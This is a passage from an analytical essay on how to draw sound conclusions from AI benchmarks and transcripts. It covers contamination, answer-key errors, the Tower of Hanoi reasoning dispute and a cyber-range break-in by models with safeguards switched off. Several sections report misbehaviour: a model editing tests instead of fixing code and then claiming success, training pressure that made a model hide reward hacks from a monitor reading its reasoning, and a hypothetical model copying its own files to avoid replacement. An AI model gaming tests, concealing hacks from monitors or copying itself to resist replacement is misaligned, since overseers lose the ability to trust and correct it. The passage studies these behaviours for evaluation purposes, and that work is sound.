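With 50,000 items in the same mix, the standard error shrinks to a tenth, but the score is still five points too high, just as taking more readings doesn't correct the thermometer that always reads half a degree too high. The narrower interval also makes the wrong score look more certain. The set of 400 items gives a less precise estimate, but it estimates the right quantity.

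The bias is five points only if the 100 contaminated items were as hard as the rest. In that case, the model would have answered about 75 of them correctly without seeing them in training, so seeing them added about 25 marks. If they were easier and the model would have answered 90 correctly anyway, the fair score is 390 out of 500, or 78%, and the bias is only two points. An evaluator could check by changing the numbers in the 100 items and seeing how far the score falls.

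Evaluators rarely know exactly which items were in a model's training data, so they often write new ones. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Measuring what Matters* takes this as a likely sign of contamination, but a drop can have other causes. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, by following the original method. Models did 11 to 14% worse on the new images. Years of tuning models to the old test could have caused this, but then the drop should have been larger for newer models, and it was smaller. The researchers attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the images.

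Random error also needs care. Only 16% of the papers in *Measuring what Matters* gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests, and the usual formula for random error can fail when items are linked. In Chandra and colleagues' evaluation, the model GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without, even though web search should help. The main reason was a chain of problems in which GLM made a sign error early and carried it through. Several of its failures came from that one mistake, so the 50 problems gave less information than 50 independent ones would.

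### Mistakes in the answer key

A wrong answer key also biases a score. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several problems that it had solved correctly. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 4% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores about 96%. Those errors account for all of its recorded failures, but only a small share of a weak model's.

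A check that starts from disagreements between the model and the answer key will miss any wrong answer in the key that the model matched. The answers in TheoPhysEval were numbers that are hard to guess, so an accidental match is unlikely, but a model and an expert could make the same mistake if both relied on the same faulty formula. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct would help find such cases.

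### Comparing a different kind of test

A second test is most useful when the two are prone to different errors, as the bubble chamber and the electronic detectors were. Harding and Sharadin describe how the language model BERT scored well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers suspected that it was using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, and BERT did much worse. More questions of the original kind would not have revealed this weakness.

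Kearns tries to separate capability from other influences by analysing many benchmarks at once. Researchers had already tried two methods. Latent factor models, which psychologists use for human abilities, attribute scores that rise and fall together to a few hidden factors. But large models do better than small ones at almost everything, so the main factor mostly reflects size (the number of adjustable parameters in a model). Scaling-law methods predict performance from size or from a summary of other scores. The version Kearns examines ignores measurement error, so it counts quirks of particular benchmarks as part of the capability.

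Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the latent factor model with scaling laws. In it, model size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, which also contain measurement error. He fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores. It fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and the dominant factor that had been a proxy for size disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

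The prediction result is the stronger evidence, because a method that had only learned the quirks of some benchmarks should do badly on others. But it does not show that the factors are capabilities. They are patterns in a table of scores, so McAllister's question about which patterns count applies to them too. Kearns also hopes that the faults of single benchmarks will average out over many, which works for independent faults. But if the same web pages contaminated most of the benchmarks, the scores on those benchmarks would all be too high, and the shared error could show up in a statistical model as ability.

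### Limiting the claim

The evidence in the invented example supports the claim that, with this prompt and these settings, the model correctly answers about 75% of unseen questions of this kind, give or take about four points. It does not yet support the claim that the model can do mathematics.

The limited claim should also include whether the model succeeds occasionally or dependably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four related questions. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

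Both figures are valid, but they are evidence for different phenomena, occasional success and dependable success. The same set of tasks can bear on both. Occasional success may be enough if someone can easily check each answer and throw away the bad ones. It is also what matters for some dangerous capabilities, where one success could do harm. A company that wants a model to process invoices unsupervised needs dependable success.

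If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer a question correctly four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If all its errors fell on the same 3% of questions, it would get four out of four on the other 97%. The measured 86% is much closer to the first case, which suggests that the errors are scattered and that a user could not avoid them by learning which few questions to skip. However, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the errors are not scattered over every kind of task.

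*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes whether a model gives the same result when an evaluator repeats a prompt from whether it does so when irrelevant details of the prompt change. A consistency requirement can conflate these two kinds of stability. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it gave the same wrong answer every time to one wording but a different answer to others.

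The choice of questions limits the claim further. Kelly and colleagues picked questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so 86% is not an estimate of how dependable these models are on easy questions in general. Chandra and colleagues wanted problems typical of research, so they did not exclude problems that agents could solve. They still limit their conclusion to well-defined calculations with checkable answers. Physicists also have to choose a good question and turn it into a calculation, and the 50 problems tested neither skill.

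Models sometimes keep the same ranking on a new test even when their scores change. On the rebuilt ImageNet, all the models scored lower but stayed in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives stronger support for claims about which models are better at classifying images than for claims about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

### How much theory the claim needs

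Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation should rest on an explicit theory of capability. Reporting an average score already assumes one, they say, because it treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which test designers use for school and university exams, makes a different assumption. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

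P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A model that gets 80% on questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of about 1.4. A model that gets 80% on questions of difficulty 1 has an ability of about 2.4. Their average scores are the same, but their estimated abilities are not.

Jo and Wilson compared four such theories on seven open-source models and eight tasks. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. The other two theories break capability into separate skills, and they gave different estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. One could explain poor film recommendations only by weak social reasoning. The other added world knowledge, which could account for some of the same failures, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

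Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state what a score means and which influences on it they treat as noise. Woodward's schema already requires assumptions of this kind. The request is compatible with Bogen and Woodward's claim that data can be reliable without a systematic explanation, because it doesn't require a detailed account of how a model produced each answer. Chadwick needed no theory of the eye to show that the Vienna observers were unreliable, and an evaluator can detect contamination with new questions without knowing how a model stores what it has memorized.

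Unlike the physicists who measured the melting point of lead, who agreed about what a melting point was even when they disagreed about the errors in a thermometer, evaluators who disagree about whether social reasoning depends on world knowledge disagree partly about what they are measuring. More careful scoring will not settle that. The demand for theory is therefore strongest for claims about hidden abilities such as social reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that little theory of measurement is necessary for the narrower claim that a model will get about 75% of similar unseen questions right. For that claim, the evaluator mainly needs enough questions that the model has not seen before, drawn fairly from the kind in the claim.

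## How to get from transcripts to a claim about what a model can do

A transcript has several parts, unlike a benchmark score. The parts are evidence for different claims, and evaluators have to check each one differently.

### Answers, actions and written reasoning

Suppose someone asks a model to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model answers that the program now passes. The log of the commands it ran and the files it changed shows that it edited the tests but not the program. Its written reasoning, the text many models produce before they act or answer, describes the tests as faulty.

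The final answer alone would suggest that the model can repair programs. The log shows that the model edited the tests and did not repair this program, and an evaluator can confirm this by looking at the files. Only the written reasoning bears on why the model edited the tests. It may have misjudged them, or its remark about faulty tests may have had nothing to do with the edit, and the files can't show which. Anyone who reads the reasoning as an account of how the model came to act is making what Woodward calls a substantive empirical assumption, namely that the account is accurate.

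### One success and twenty failures

If a model completes a hard task once without help, it can do that task under those conditions. This conclusion assumes only that the model really completed the task, that nobody had given it the answer, and that luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck could easily explain one right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not a long attack on a computer network in which dozens of steps have to work.

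Failures show less. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is

(1 − p)²⁰

which drops to 5% when p is about 0.14. An evaluator who sees no success in 20 tries can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 14%. Five failures leave room for a rate of 45%, and even 100 failures leave room for 3%.

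The AI Security Institute found a capability of this kind when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would see only failures about a third of the time. The institute also recorded how far each attempt got. The model completed 22 steps on average, so even its failed attempts were evidence of considerable skill.

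The 14% figure also applies only to more tries of the same kind. Repeating a test 20 times with a badly worded prompt doesn't show how the model would do with a better one. To argue that a model cannot do something at all, evaluators have to vary the prompts, tools and time allowed, and show that it still fails. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that a model succeeds reliably, where a single failure can be stronger evidence than a single success.

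### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which argued from models' failures and drew an immediate reply. They tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

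Puzzles have advantages over published mathematics questions, which may be in a model's training data. The experimenters could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and a simulator could check every move. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 25 samples at each puzzle size. They also compared Claude and DeepSeek with versions that answer without long reasoning.

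The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below the limit on output length. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize, and suggested that they face a fundamental limit.

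Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse was mostly an artifact of the test. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where the original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Those puzzles have no solution, so a perfect solver would also have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from a revised version of the paper. They pointed out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

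Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A full solution for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, at about 10 tokens a move. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks, which fits this estimate. But listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit.

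He suggested instead that models cut long lists short. In someone else's rerun of the puzzle, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If a model merely stopped early, the moves it did list should be correct. But Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Stopping early may account for some of the failures on larger puzzles, but it does not account for these wrong moves.

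#### How a small error rate can look like a collapse

Lawsen's paper also includes a calculation that matters more than the token limit. A solver who gets each move right with probability p, and never corrects a mistake, completes n moves perfectly with probability pⁿ. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles n. Lawsen applied the formula to tokens, whereas the table applies it to moves, using two invented accuracy rates.

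| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost none | almost none |

In both columns, the solver is equally good at each move, whatever the puzzle's size, yet the share of perfect solutions collapses as the puzzles get larger. The second rate was chosen to match DeepSeek-R1, which solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. At that rate, it should solve about 3% with nine disks, which is where Shojaee and colleagues report its collapse. The data could therefore show this collapse even if the model's ability did not change between seven disks and ten.

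Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that random token choices cause the collapse. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. With this randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks, so random picks were not the main cause. But a model can also make mistakes without randomness, and those mistakes accumulate over a long list, so the experiment does not rule out the explanation in the table.

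Other results do count against a constant error rate. At a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move on average, however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. It was also nearly perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, so length cannot explain that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, which would make familiarity a confounder.

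#### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen then changed the task, asking several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that writing such a program does not test whether a model can work through the steps itself.

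Their follow-up suggests a way to reconcile the two results. They put the method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Performance did not improve in the Tower of Hanoi or in Checker Jumping. If the models already knew the method, giving it to them again would not help, and they would still make a mistake somewhere in a long list of moves. On this reading, both papers are right about the Tower of Hanoi, because the models could state the procedure but could not write out hundreds of moves without error. Whether that is a failure of "reasoning" depends on what the word means, as it did in the dispute about social reasoning.

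All of these models date from 2025, and we can infer little about their successors from the point of collapse. In the simple model behind the table, halving the error rate moves the curve by only about one disk, so a model that made a hundredth as many mistakes would manage six or seven more disks. The formula doesn't apply to a model that notices and corrects its mistakes. When the AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's models a much harder network to attack, it found that newer models can recover from mistakes over many hours of work.

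### A break-in and its conditions

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for models to find, so the two models had to discover a way in.

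GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth. The calculation for failures also applies to successes. If a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is above about 78%. These results are strong evidence of a dependable capability, at least on this network.

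Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest run. The fastest run shows what is possible, but the median is a better guide to what an attacker should expect.

The conditions of the test belong in the claim:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. This makes the test better evidence of what the models can do, and poor evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do.
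- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. The runs therefore do not show whether the models could escape detection in a real company.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, though no login credentials. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold.

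The models still succeeded, but the setup error means that they took over a network from a foothold inside it rather than breaking in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. That left fewer ways in but also less to search through, so this test alone can't show whether a larger network would be harder.

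The result supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and an initial foothold, can compromise a small, hardened network that nobody is actively defending. This is narrower than "AI can hack companies", but it is still a serious capability. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes may be able to do more than the test required.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to Thesis9, the institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The failures are good evidence that Sol was much less capable than the Astra models under the same conditions, but only weak evidence that it could never have got in.

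### When the written reasoning stops matching the behaviour

In the cyber range, the institute could check for success by looking at the state of the network. Evaluators often want to know about behaviour that is harder to see from outside, so they look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. Google described a case where those signs became less reliable during training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. In reward hacking, a model earns a high grade without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests instead of the program.

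During training, words and phrases about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that reads the reasoning and catches every hack mentioned there would catch about 89 of every 100 hacks at the start of the run and about 64 at the end. A cruder monitor that only counted words about hacking would do worse, showing a large improvement while the solutions showed more signs of hacking. Comparing early and late transcripts would also mislead, because the error grew during the run. A constant error, like that of a thermometer that always reads half a degree too high, would not distort the measured change.

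In a similar run without this pressure, after Google had made the reasoning no longer visible in training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, probably made the model stop mentioning its hacks. Google could see the problem because it also checked the solutions for features that suggest hacking. Those features can mislead too, but pressure on the reasoning does not directly teach a model to hide them.

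The written reasoning was still somewhat useful at the end of the run, since the model mentioned most of its hacks there. A transcript is good evidence of cheating when the model writes that it is going to cheat and then does so. If the model doesn't mention cheating, the evaluator needs to know how often it cheats without saying so, and that rate can change with training.

### Anecdotes, controls and reasons to run an experiment

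The most widely discussed transcripts often show a model that appears to deceive its users or resist being shut down. Researchers call it scheming when a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for, and they urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

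An invented experiment shows why an anecdote is weak evidence here. Researchers tell a model that another system will replace it tomorrow, and in one run it copies its own files to a different server. The transcript shows that the model can copy the files. It doesn't show that the model did so to avoid being replaced, because that is a claim about cause, and there is no other run to compare this one with.

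As a control, the researchers give the model the same task without the message about replacement. If it copies the files in 12 of 100 runs with the message and 11 of 100 without it, the message made little or no difference, and the model may have been making backups. If it copies them in 12 of 100 runs with the message and none without it, the message matters. Even then, the model might have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine. The researchers could test that by making the message read less like fiction, or by changing it to say that some other model will be replaced.

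As with the parapsychology experiments, a critic can reject the first interpretation without knowing why the model copied the files. But someone deciding whether to deploy the model should not ignore the transcript while waiting for a better experiment. If copying the files could do serious harm, one instance is reason to restrict the model's access to them, whatever the motive.

A striking transcript can also suggest what to test. Lawsen used the model's remark about length to argue that the Tower of Hanoi test didn't distinguish knowing a method from writing out every move, and then asked for a program instead of the moves. The remark came from a single output, so it could not show why models failed in general, but it suggested a test whose result could have counted against Lawsen's argument.

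Testing a claim suggested by a transcript requires new runs. If someone reads 1,000 transcripts and publishes the strangest, that transcript can't show how often such things happen, because it was chosen for being strange. The researchers should decide beforehand what will count as the behaviour, run the model many times with and without the suspected cause, and report every run, including those where nothing unusual happens.
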